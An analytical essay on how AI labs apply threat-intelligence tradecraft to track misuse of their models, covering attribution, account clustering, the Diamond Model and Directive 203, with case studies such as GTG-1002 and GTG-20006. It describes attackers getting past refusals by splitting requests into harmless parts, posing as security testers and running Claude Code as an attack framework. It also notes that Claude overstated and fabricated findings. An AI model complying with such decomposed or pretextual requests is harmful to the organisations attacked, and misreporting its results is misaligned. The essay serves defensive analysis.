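# Using threat intelligence methods to track misuse of frontier AI models

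## What threat intelligence is and what an AI lab can see

Threat intelligence is the collection and analysis of evidence about attackers, so that others can detect, stop or prepare for them. The field developed around computer break-ins. Security companies produce much of this intelligence from the incidents their customers hire them to clean up, and government agencies, software makers, social media platforms and independent researchers also contribute. Its readers include technicians searching company logs for suspicious internet addresses and ministers deciding whether to accuse another state. NIST (2017), the US standards agency, defines threat information broadly, as anything that might help an organisation protect itself against a threat or detect what an attacker is doing.

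Since 2024, the makers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have also taken up threat intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google employ investigators who look for people using their models for hacking, fraud, propaganda and other harm, and they publish some of their findings. They have borrowed threat intelligence's vocabulary and many of its methods, some of which suit AI misuse better than others.

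Threat intelligence connects evidence from many exchanges, while a refusal or an automatic filter deals with only one. This matters because much harmful work consists of exchanges that look innocent on their own. In a case from the October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a Russian-speaking malware developer asked ChatGPT for openly malicious code, and the model refused. The developer then asked for parts, such as code to convert a program into a form that runs directly in memory, or code to read the login details a browser has stored. OpenAI judged that the developer probably assembled the parts into malware elsewhere. Its evidence included repeated work on the same code across several accounts and posts in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals, neither of which is available to a filter that checks single requests.

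In an invented example, three accounts use a chatbot in the same week. One asks for a polite Dutch translation of a message about an undelivered parcel, another wants a web page with a card-payment form, and the third asks how to send fifty thousand text messages cheaply. Each request looks harmless on its own, so no sensible filter would stop it. But an investigator notices that one prepaid card paid for all three accounts, and that the same web address appears in the Dutch message and in the code of the payment page. The accounts now form a cluster, which is a set of accounts or incidents that analysts judge to belong together, whether or not they know who is behind it. The web address is an indicator, a technical trace that others can search for in their own records. A phone company, for example, could look for it in the texts it carries. Luring people to a fake payment page by text message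 is a technique, a way of carrying out one step of an attack. Techniques tend to outlast indicators, because a fraudster can register a new web address in minutes but needs longer to learn another way of stealing cards. Attribution is a judgement about who carried out the activity and, separately, about who ordered or paid for it. If the investigator concluded that a particular man in Rotterdam runs the accounts, concluding that a gang abroad pays him would be a separate attribution, and the prepaid card might be no evidence for it.

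### Three questions about who did it

Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) separates attribution to a machine, to the person pressing the keys, and to the party ultimately responsible. Lin argued that which of these matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. At an AI lab, the account largely takes the place of the machine, so analysts ask which accounts belong together, which person or organisation operates them, and who sponsors the work. A lab that only wants to ban a network can stop once it has grouped the accounts, but a prosecutor needs to identify a person, and a government considering sanctions needs to identify the sponsor. Lin pointed out that identifying the sponsor is a legal and political judgement as well as a factual one.

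Investigators sometimes can't even establish whether accounts belong to the same operation. In June 2026 OpenAI found that an X account, part of an operation it had traced to China, had posted images that fake accounts from an earlier operation had also shared. It called the overlap insufficient to establish a connection conclusively. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes a bolder link between several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. They used their own tools and routines, but Anthropic judged them part of one operation because their approaches and objectives matched. Such similarities are weaker evidence than a shared payment card because criminals often copy each other's methods.

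Another case from Anthropic shows that a lab can learn a lot about operators and still know little about who, if anyone, sponsors them. The company gives each actor it tracks a GTG (Generative Threat Group) number. Under GTG-10007, it described Chinese-speaking operators, probably living in Changsha, who used its model Claude to hunt for software flaws and probe foreign government networks. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic called the operation espionage and said that the material the operators gathered matched state intelligence priorities, but this would fit a team hoping to sell to the state as well as one working for it. Anthropic also reported that the hands-on part of the intrusions concentrated on victims inside China, which is odd for foreign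 espionage.

A lab sometimes bans accounts without attributing them to a particular actor. The security firm Trellix had described a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions, and OpenAI banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts whose activity overlapped with it. The accounts' language, working hours and themes were consistent with what the security community believes about North Korean hackers, but OpenAI said it could not make the attribution independently.

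### What a lab sees and what it misses

A lab can see the prompts people type and the outputs the model returns. It also has sign-up details, payment records and the network addresses from which people connect. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reports that threat actors, the people or groups behind harmful activity, mostly used ChatGPT in an intermediate phase of their operations, after they had acquired email addresses and social media accounts but before they released finished posts or malware. Email and internet providers are better placed to see the preparations, and social media platforms are better placed to see the results.

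The main advantage of the middle position is that a lab can see what threat actors are planning. CyberAv3ngers, a group that public reporting links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, had a record of attacking industrial controllers in water systems. The group asked ChatGPT which industrial routers are common in Jordan and what the default passwords of certain devices are, and OpenAI used such questions to list other technologies that the group might try to exploit. A lab also has records of attempts that came to nothing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) includes operators who asked for insulting comments about the Chinese dissident Li Ying. The model refused to write them, and no social media platform would have had a record of the request.

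A security firm working inside a victim's network has nearly the opposite view. It can recover the malware, establish which machines the intruder reached and estimate what data left, but it has to infer the planning. A social media platform sees the fake accounts, their posts and the audience, but usually not the drafting. The Iranian influence operation that Microsoft calls Storm-2035 shows how these partial views can be combined (an influence operation is a deceptive effort to sway opinion, usually while hiding who runs it). According to OpenAI, Microsoft exposed a set of web domains in August 2024. OpenAI used that report to find related ChatGPT accounts, and saw that the same people were also writing posts for X and Instagram. It shared this finding, and Meta, which owns Instagram, publicly confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to an Iranian campaign from 2021 aimed at users in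 Scotland. Nobody had publicly linked the two campaigns before. Outsiders can check the domains and Meta's confirmation, but they have to take OpenAI's word for the ChatGPT activity that connects them.

Labs can now observe more of some attacks because models have begun to carry them out. In the 2025 case of the Russian-speaking malware developer, OpenAI stated that nobody had used its models to run the tools and that it could not verify anything that happened off its platform. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing operations in which Claude itself, working as an agent, ran commands on victims' systems and sorted the stolen data. When a model carries out an intrusion, the results of each command come back to it as text, so the lab can follow the intrusion closely. That is how Anthropic could report that one attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's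 cloud environment in roughly three hours. The lab's view is still partial. Some details in the same report are the operators' own claims, such as their ability to control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes, and claims typed into a chatbot are weak evidence of what the operators actually did.

An AI lab sees little of what happens outside its own service. It usually cannot tell whether a victim paid a ransom or whether anybody believed a fake article. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) mentions propagandists who had used AI tools to help produce articles and other material, none of which Google had then found in circulation. A lab also cannot see how people use rival models, or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The same Google report describes a previously unknown software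 flaw that criminals planned to exploit on a large scale. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and write the attack code, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanatory notes and an invented severity score. It did not believe that the model was its own Gemini. If that is right, Gemini's logs would have held nothing about the case. Google found the code because it also runs a conventional threat intelligence business, including Mandiant, which investigates intrusions into victims' systems. Labs without such a business depend more on partners.

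Even within its own service, a lab cannot see everything. Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the lab does not store their prompts and outputs after responding, so an investigator who becomes suspicious a week later may have little to read. Proxy resellers send many customers' requests through their own accounts, which hides who the customers are. Stolen access keys are worse, because they make an attacker's requests look like those of an honest company and can lead an investigator who trusts the account records to accuse the victim. Anthropic described a French-speaking hacktivist who searched public software packages for exposed keys and rotated between them so that the traffic blended with that of the keys' owners.

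### From detection to sharing

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the work into six steps, most of which would be familiar to a security firm: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share.

Detection draws on automatic tools, the company's enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Outside leads are important. For example, OpenAI learned from a tip that SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, was emailing malware to OpenAI employees. It then examined the infrastructure behind the campaign and found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure. The CyberAv3ngers case also began with a tip. Labs therefore find some actors because others have already found them, and a group that no one has identified is more likely to go unnoticed. Staff then review the activity to understand what the actor was doing and how. OpenAI reported in 2024 that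 its AI tools had cut some of this analysis from days to minutes, although the analysis still needed human judgement throughout.

Attribution comes next, but only "where the evidence allows", in Anthropic's words. Disruption, which means banning the accounts, does not depend on attribution. A ban cuts off the actor's access, but it also ends the lab's view of the actor, who may go elsewhere. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called A2Z. It was later able to connect the actor behind A2Z to an operation that Anthropic had exposed on Claude, because Anthropic had published enough detail.

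The strengthening step has the least precedent in older threat intelligence, because a lab owns the tool being misused and can change it, while a security firm cannot redesign an attacker's tools. Anthropic says it uses findings to improve its classifiers (the automatic filters that flag suspect use), its policies and its product safeguards. Outsiders can confirm very little of this, since publishing the filters in detail would help people evade them. In the last step, sharing, the lab passes findings to governments, partner organisations and the public "when relevant". The lab decides what is relevant, without the standing arrangements that banks and other industries have built in their Information Sharing and Analysis Centers.

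### Public reports since 2024

OpenAI says its public threat reporting began in February 2024. That month its partner Microsoft proposed a set of AI-related techniques for ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers work. In May, OpenAI reported on covert influence operations and credited years of detailed reporting by social media platforms and independent researchers with making its investigations possible. Google followed in January 2025 with *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, and Anthropic published its first report in March. Anthropic published again in August and November 2025. The November report described GTG-1002, a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which Claude did much of the hacking.

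Reports have since become more frequent. Google issued an update in February 2026 and three more by mid-November. OpenAI added shorter reports on single campaigns, including *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, which describes accounts promoting a supposed expert institute. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic published its largest collection on 10 September 2026, covering seven areas of harm, from cyber operations to biological misuse.

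The reports can't show how fast misuse is growing, because different companies chose the cases, from different services and for different reasons. In order, though, they seem to show a steep rise. In October 2024 OpenAI had seen no meaningful breakthroughs in attackers' ability to create new malware or build viral audiences. A year later Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malware in active use that relied on AI to alter its behaviour while running. By September 2026 AI was directly executing or coordinating most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described. An upward trend is believable, given how much more capable the models have become.

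The labs are fairly open that the cases they publish are not representative. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI called its 2024 cases a sample meant to illustrate variety. Labs can also only choose from the cases they detect, so careful actors and those behind resellers are probably under-represented.

Enforcement totals do not show how common misuse is. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million of the preceding six months. That total combines bans for harmful use, breaches of its terms of service and use from unsupported countries. The increase could reflect more misuse, more users, better detection or a drive against bulk registrations. Anthropic upheld about 42,000 of the 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, roughly one in ten, but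 that rate is weak evidence about the accuracy of the millions of bans that nobody appealed. The closest published figure to a misuse rate may be OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. Only OpenAI can check that estimate, because doing so would take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations.

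## Tracking groups across accounts: from five state-linked groups to GTG-20006

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that five government-linked hacking groups had been using OpenAI's models, and that OpenAI had closed the accounts it had identified. Microsoft already tracked all five. The table lists Microsoft's names for the groups, other researchers' names for overlapping groups, and what each group wanted from the models.

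| Microsoft's name | Linked to | Other names | Main uses of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence (GRU) | APT28, Fancy Bear | Research on satellite communication and radar imaging, scripting |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Kimsuky, Velvet Chollima | Finding defence experts, understanding known software flaws, drafting phishing text |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten, Yellow Liderc | Phishing emails, app and web code, ways for malware to avoid detection |
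| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Aquatic Panda, ControlX, RedHotel, Bronze University | Research on companies and security tools, debugging, probable phishing text |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | APT4, Maverick Panda | Translating technical papers, public information on intelligence agencies, coding |

According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), its analysts collected activity from infrastructure the groups were known to use and passed it to OpenAI. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors at the time, 160 of them state groups. OpenAI could then search its records for matching accounts, read what their users had asked for, and shut them down. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) credits the disruption to "collaboration and information sharing with Microsoft".

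OpenAI could hardly have linked the accounts to state groups on its own, because most of the requests were unremarkable. An engineering student might ask about radar imaging, and Microsoft compared Salmon Typhoon's questions to ordinary use of a search engine. Salmon Typhoon also asked for code that looked malicious, which the model refused to write. An investigator might notice an account because of such a refusal, but couldn't tell from it that a Chinese state group was behind the account.

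Neither company published the evidence that tied particular accounts to particular groups, so outsiders have to trust Microsoft's tracking and OpenAI's matching. The two announcements also amount to one source, since the companies were partners and worked from the same leads. Microsoft did note that Crimson Sandstorm's requests resembled its known behaviour, but this is mild support at best, because once analysts believe an account belongs to a hacking group, almost any request for code or a persuasive email will seem to fit.

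### The Diamond Model

Going from a group's servers to its chatbot accounts is an example of pivoting, or using one piece of evidence to find another. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) gave pivoting a formal structure. It breaks an attack into events and describes each event by four features, drawn as the corners of a diamond. An adversary uses a capability (a tool or technique) over some infrastructure (such as a domain, server or email account) against a victim. Analysts attach a confidence value to each corner. They can also leave a corner blank and use the blanks to decide what to look for next.

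Lines join the corners and mark the routes an investigator can take. In Caltagirone and colleagues' example, a company finds malware on its network, which takes it from the victim to the capability. It takes the malware apart and finds the domain the attacker uses to control it, which is infrastructure. The domain leads to an internet address, and the company's firewall logs show which of its other machines have contacted that address and are therefore also victims. The registration record for the address may then reveal the adversary. This last step often fails because attackers register under false names, but analysts can track a false name that an attacker keeps using.

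The model also covers how to group events. Analysts first have to settle which question they want to answer, because the features that show who carried out an attack may differ from those that show who wrote the malware. They then choose the features that matter for that question, give each a weight, and group the events that are sufficiently alike.

Unlike a security firm, an AI lab usually starts at the adversary corner. Caltagirone and colleagues expected this corner to be blank for most events, at least at first. They thought starting from the adversary was probably the hardest approach, because it requires access like the FBI's when it monitored the phone calls of a hacking group called the Phonemasters. A lab has something close to this access whenever an attacker types instructions into its model, and it can work from there to the victims.

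### GTG-20006 and the hotel networks

The Russian espionage case in Anthropic's September 2026 report has evidence for all four corners of the Diamond Model. The adversary corner includes a Russian speaker with the handle "JackPoterz", whom Anthropic describes as one of GTG-20006's operators. The capabilities include two families of Windows malware, a phone hacking kit, a browser password stealer, and a phishing platform that imitated government bodies. The infrastructure includes disposable servers and domains that AI workflows researched, registered and configured.

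Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations among the victims and intended victims, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Many had some connection to Ukraine or to military drones. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, which it then spent several days taking apart. It also took over the WhatsApp accounts of Ukrainian targets, turning off read receipts so that the owners wouldn't notice. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa, a victim that fits the pattern less well. Either a state intelligence service or a criminal might want those records.

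In the hotel operation, the group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It used stolen administrator passwords to change their DNS records, which direct a device to the right server when someone types a web address. Guests' traffic then went to servers that the group controlled, where it had prepared fake repair or update messages to persuade guests to install malware. The group combined what it learned from guests' devices with guest information stolen from hotel management systems to pick out people such as Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. The Wi-Fi companies were therefore at the victim corner in one event and the infrastructure corner in the next. An analyst who stopped at the hacked Wi-Fi company might conclude that the attackers were interested in the hospitality trade, a kind of mistake that Caltagirone and colleagues had warned about.

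Security firms often connect attacks by finding identical malware files, but AI makes this method less reliable. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild any that was caught until it went undetected. A file's fingerprint might then be useful only until the next rebuild. An outside firm could easily mistake two versions for unrelated tools, whereas Anthropic could see them being made in the same workflow.

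### What Microsoft's report adds

Microsoft had described the hotel campaign, which it called CaptiveCrunch, six weeks before Anthropic did. Microsoft (2026) attributed it to a cluster called Storm-2945, which it judged to be part of Midnight Blizzard. The US and UK governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Microsoft's reasons included similar victims, similar ways of extracting email, and a shared preference for device code phishing, in which the attacker starts a login and tricks the victim into approving it on a genuine Microsoft page. In April 2026, Microsoft had exposed another operation that hijacked DNS, by Forest Blizzard, the military intelligence group from the 2024 disclosure. It tracked the two separately despite some similarities in method.

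The two companies' accounts are consistent with each other. Microsoft had not established how the attackers got into the hotel networks, but it noticed that many of the networks used similar equipment and management systems, and suspected that the attackers had access to a shared service. The Wi-Fi companies in Anthropic's report provide that kind of service. Microsoft found malware that installed itself as "Cloud Sync Service" and a control panel branded "CloudSync Console", while Anthropic lists a Windows tool called CloudSyncSvc. Both companies also describe malware that blocks updates that would help the victim's computer detect new threats.

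Anthropic's view of the planning also suggests a different purpose for the campaign. According to Anthropic, the operators were particularly interested in hotel guests connected with Ukraine. The security firm ReliaQuest, which reported part of the activity on 23 July, thought the attackers wanted corporate travellers' accounts, and ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026) relayed a similar report, with sightings in several US cities, India and Saudi Arabia. That was a reasonable conclusion to draw from the hotel networks, since business travellers were among the people caught. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's claim about Ukraine, because it depends on what the operators did in Claude, but any company can look for signs of the campaign in its own logs using the four domains, six internet addresses and two file fingerprints that Microsoft published.

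Microsoft and Anthropic cannot be counted as independent sources, because Microsoft thanked both Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, and readers cannot tell which company each finding originally came from. The matching tool names are good evidence that Microsoft and Anthropic were looking at the same operation. They are weaker evidence that the operation belongs to Midnight Blizzard, because both companies could be relying on the same clues.

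Anthropic says its attribution is "consistent with public reporting" linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a phrase that gives no confidence level. It means Anthropic endorses the link, or at least found nothing that conflicts with it. It doesn't mean Anthropic would have identified Midnight Blizzard from the Claude accounts without Microsoft's work. A Russian speaker who steals Ukrainian drone technology could also work for Russian military intelligence, or be a contractor selling to either service.

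The claim that the SVR used Claude to hack hotels therefore depends on three judgements. Anthropic connected the Claude accounts to the hotel campaign, Microsoft connected the campaign to Midnight Blizzard, and the two governments connected Midnight Blizzard to the SVR. The claim is probably right, but most of the public argument for it comes from Microsoft and the governments. Anthropic mainly contributed a close view of how the operators worked.

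### Two students and an unknown customer

Anthropic had nearly the opposite problem with GTG-10007, the operation it traced to Chinese speakers probably living in Changsha, because it knew a good deal about the operators and much less about whom they worked for. Much as Lin did, Caltagirone and colleagues distinguished the operator, who carries out the intrusion, from the customer, who benefits from it, though the two may be the same person. Of the two students Anthropic identified, the one looking for an offensive hacking job had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing at another, QiAnXin. These details explain much of the operator's background but don't identify a customer.

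The students might have been working for the state, hoping to sell to it, helping a contractor, or building a record to impress an employer. The job interview slightly favours the last explanation, although a contractor's part-time helper might also want a permanent job. Students can have a government sponsor, but internships or interviews at security companies don't establish that these students had one.

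One of the group's automated workflows identified more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. Thirteen AI agents ran on a schedule, collecting public material such as US military contract postings and documents on doctrine. The material matched state intelligence priorities, but because it was public, the match is weak evidence that a state had asked for it. The system then scored and summarised the material in the style of an intelligence report and delivered the digests to a distribution portal, which is a better clue. Investigators might find the customer if they could establish who read the digests.

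The choice of victims makes state direction less certain. Anthropic says the hands-on work targeted only victims inside China, where the operators stole student data from an education company and gained access to a retailer's production systems. It also says the group retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in South-East Asia. Both statements can be true only if AI agents took those records without much direct involvement from an operator. Foreign government data would interest a spy agency, but the attacks on Chinese companies look more like crime or practice. To name a sponsor, Anthropic would need evidence such as payments, instructions or a contract.

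### When to merge clusters

It is difficult to decide how many groups the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates form. Anthropic tracks them together as GTG-50014. One affiliate, a French-speaking operator known as "frkoo", among other aliases, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. Another specialised in breaking into software companies to reach their customers, and after one such breach it extracted data belonging to roughly 200 customer organisations. Anthropic grouped the affiliates because their approaches and objectives were similar, and it laid out a common sequence from harvesting credentials to extortion.

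The sequence adds little to the case for a merger, because Anthropic describes opportunistic hackers in general as looking for exposed credentials, going straight for customer data and then demanding money. Shared proceeds, a common store of stolen data or messages assigning work would be more persuasive. So would several affiliates using the same stolen key to Claude, but Anthropic doesn't make clear whether they did. Outsiders can check that ShinyHunters exists and extorts companies, but they have little means of checking which of these operators belong to it.

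The Diamond Model's "activity group families," which Caltagirone and colleagues proposed, may suit the case better. A family links groups that analysts track separately but that have something in common at a higher level, such as a crime boss who funds and directs them. Analysts could keep frkoo and the software-company specialist as separate clusters and record a suspected ShinyHunters connection at the family level. If the connection turned out to be wrong, they could remove it without re-sorting the evidence for each cluster.

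Wrong mergers are hard to undo because the merged groups grow. Suppose the prepaid card from the invented parcel fraud belonged to a shop that sells ready-made chatbot accounts. The shop's customers might all share that card without having met. An analyst who merged their accounts would treat strangers as one group, and would then search for more accounts resembling any of them. Caltagirone and colleagues described this kind of error and pointed to public tools and shared hosting as common causes. Such errors can get innocent users banned, spread an attribution from one member to everyone else, and exaggerate what a single attacker can do. The exaggeration could arise from Anthropic's report, which refers to "this threat actor's operational tempo" and then lists several fast breaches, so a reader can't easily tell whether one person achieved them all or several affiliates achieved one each.

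Wrongly splitting one group into several is harder to notice. A lab that treats one group as five may ban two of its accounts and leave the others running. Each piece may look too small to investigate, and victims may never learn that they share an attacker and could share information. The lab also overcounts threat actors. Without Microsoft's leads in 2024, OpenAI might have mistaken the five state groups for unrelated users asking about radar and code.

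Which mistake is worse depends on what the lab plans to do. A loose cluster may be good enough for further monitoring, since a mistaken link mostly wastes an analyst's time. A ban needs stronger evidence, and a public accusation needs even stronger evidence. Caltagirone and colleagues recommended re-examining groups from time to time, which is much easier if analysts have recorded why they linked each account to a group and how sure they were.

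Labs also need to weigh some evidence differently. Anthropic reports that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation, because AI has given individuals abilities that once required a team. Several of the operations it studied used PentAGI, a public framework for automated hacking, or tools derived from it. Two attackers who ask the same model for the same kind of program may also get similar code. Such similarities should therefore count for less than they did in 2013. But AI agents also leave some distinctive evidence. GTG-10007 saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions so that its agents could resume where they had stopped. Finding the same private file in two accounts would link them much more strongly than a shared technique could.

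### Names and numbers

Threat actors have many names because each company names the cluster of activity it can see. Microsoft (2023) introduced the company's current weather-themed names, in which Blizzard indicates Russia, Typhoon China, Sleet North Korea and Sandstorm Iran. "Storm" with a number indicates a cluster that is new or still developing. The group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard is the one that the security company CrowdStrike calls Cozy Bear and other researchers call APT29 or UNC2452.

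The first digit of Anthropic's GTG numbers seems to indicate the kind of group. Numbers for the Chinese hacking cases begin with 1, the Russian one with 2, and those for criminals and hacktivists with 5. The pattern doesn't cover every case, since a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic is GTG-04001.

The numbering also seems to have changed. In September 2026 Anthropic mentioned "GTG-10002, as previously reported" as an example of a group that had built its own autonomous attack framework. This matches GTG-1002, the suspected state-sponsored group from its November 2025 report, so Anthropic has probably added a digit. A database that searches for exact labels would wrongly treat them as two groups.

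In June 2025, Microsoft and CrowdStrike began matching their names for the same threat actors. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* describes a reference guide for translating between the companies' naming systems, and says Google's Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 will contribute. CrowdStrike says the two companies had matched more than 80 actors by the time of the announcement. Analysts from both companies compared what they knew directly, whereas earlier guides mostly relied on outside researchers who guessed from published reports which names belonged together.

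The companies didn't try to agree on one set of names. CrowdStrike considers a universal naming standard impractical and perhaps impossible, because companies see different parts of an actor's activity and group it by different criteria. One company's cluster may cover half of another's, or parts of two. Microsoft reflected this in its 2024 profiles by saying that its groups "overlap" with those other researchers track.

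AI labs could join such a guide and keep their own labels, provided it distinguished overlaps from exact matches. Anthropic says Microsoft's CaptiveCrunch report covers the delivery method GTG-20006 used, which is a narrower claim than saying GTG-20006 and Storm-2945 are the same group. Microsoft may not have seen all of GTG-20006's work, and some people in Storm-2945 may never have used Claude. On the public evidence, the guide should list GTG-20006 beside Storm-2945 as a probable overlap, not as another name for Cozy Bear, which would be a stronger claim than Anthropic has made.

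## The GTG-1002 report judged by intelligence standards

In November 2025, Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, of using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. It gave the details in a 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and a shorter blog post with the same title. Anthropic had no earlier work by others to cite in support, as it did when it linked GTG-20006 to Russia in September 2026 and could cite Microsoft and two governments. US intelligence agencies have written rules for such judgements. Companies don't have to follow the rules, but they are a useful test of the GTG-1002 report.

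### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. It says little about how, except that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, later testified at a congressional hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The relevant passage of the transcript is garbled, but he seems to have said that Anthropic detected the operation within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity.

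The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Attempts are easily mistaken for breaches. For example, CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by reporting at least 30 breaches.

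The attackers had built a framework that steered Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) through an attack. An operator entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small technical jobs for several copies of Claude. It also connected Claude to common open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

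In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and checking that the code worked. An operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours inside a database, copying account details, creating a hidden account for later access and sorting the stolen data by intelligence value. The operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

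Anthropic's best-known figure is that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The full report applies this figure to "tactical operations", while Anthropic's post applies it to the whole campaign. The difference matters because Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the share. It can't have just compared working times, at least if its two examples are typical, because people account for only about 3 to 5 per cent of the total time in them when the shortest times are paired with each other and the longest with each other. Klein also estimated that the work would have needed a team of about ten without AI, which is easier to understand but still as hard to check.

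The original post contained a larger error, the claim that the AI made "thousands of requests per second". On 14 November, the day after publication, Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and noted the correction at the foot of the page. The first figure was probably hundreds of times too high. Several requests a second is still faster than anyone can type, so the corrected figure supports the claim that software was driving Claude. But Anthropic goes too far in treating the pace as proof of an autonomous attack, because a simple script can send requests that quickly and the rate doesn't show how closely people supervised the results.

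According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings to the operators and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The false claims are also in the lab's logs, so an analyst who believed every success Claude reported would overestimate the damage. Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions but doesn't explain how.

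### Directive 203

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies produced a flawed estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. According to the National Intelligence University, it was one of several estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted Congress to demand regular reviews of how well the agencies' reports expressed uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the current version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015.

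The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine standards of tradecraft, under which analysts should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources
2. express uncertainty and explain where it comes from
3. separate evidence from assumptions and judgements
4. assess plausible alternative explanations
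5. address what the analysis means for its readers
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain whether a judgement has changed since earlier reports
8. make accurate judgements, and not avoid difficult ones for fear of being wrong
9. use charts, maps or pictures where they help

For likelihood, analysts have to choose from two sets of terms, and ODNI gives each term a range.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
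|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood. It depends on how much good evidence there is, how sound the reasoning is and how well the analysts understand the subject. If a laboratory has tested a coin and found it fair, the chance of heads is 50 per cent and confidence in that figure is high. Someone handed a bent coin might also guess 50 per cent, but with low confidence. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. ODNI doesn't define low, moderate or high confidence, so the label is of little use unless the analyst gives reasons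 for it.

Anthropic's post expressed "high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group. That sentence obeys the rule because it doesn't also state a likelihood, but the rest of the post gives no likelihood or reasons either. The full report states as fact that the group is Chinese and state-sponsored, without a confidence level. Graham repeated the "high confidence" in his written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, where he named the Chinese Communist Party as the sponsor.

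### Grading what operators type

The directive requires analysts to describe how credible their sources are. One method is the Admiralty code, which NATO forces use. It gives the source a letter: A for completely reliable, B for usually reliable, C for fairly reliable, D for not usually reliable, E for unreliable, and F if nobody can judge. The information gets a number: 1 if other sources confirm it, 2 if it is probably true, 3 if possibly true, 4 if doubtful, 5 if improbable, and 6 if nobody can judge. The two ratings are separate, so information from an unreliable source is rated E1 if other sources confirm it.

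A lab's logs are excellent evidence of what a user typed. Judging whether it is true means assessing the user, who usually starts with a reliability rating of F because the lab knows nothing about their record. GTG-1002's claim to be testing defences would be rated F5 once Anthropic had seen the group stealing data. The same rating would apply to the claim of an operator in Anthropic's September 2026 report who posed as a US defence manufacturer while drafting a weapons proposal that Anthropic believes was for the Chinese navy.

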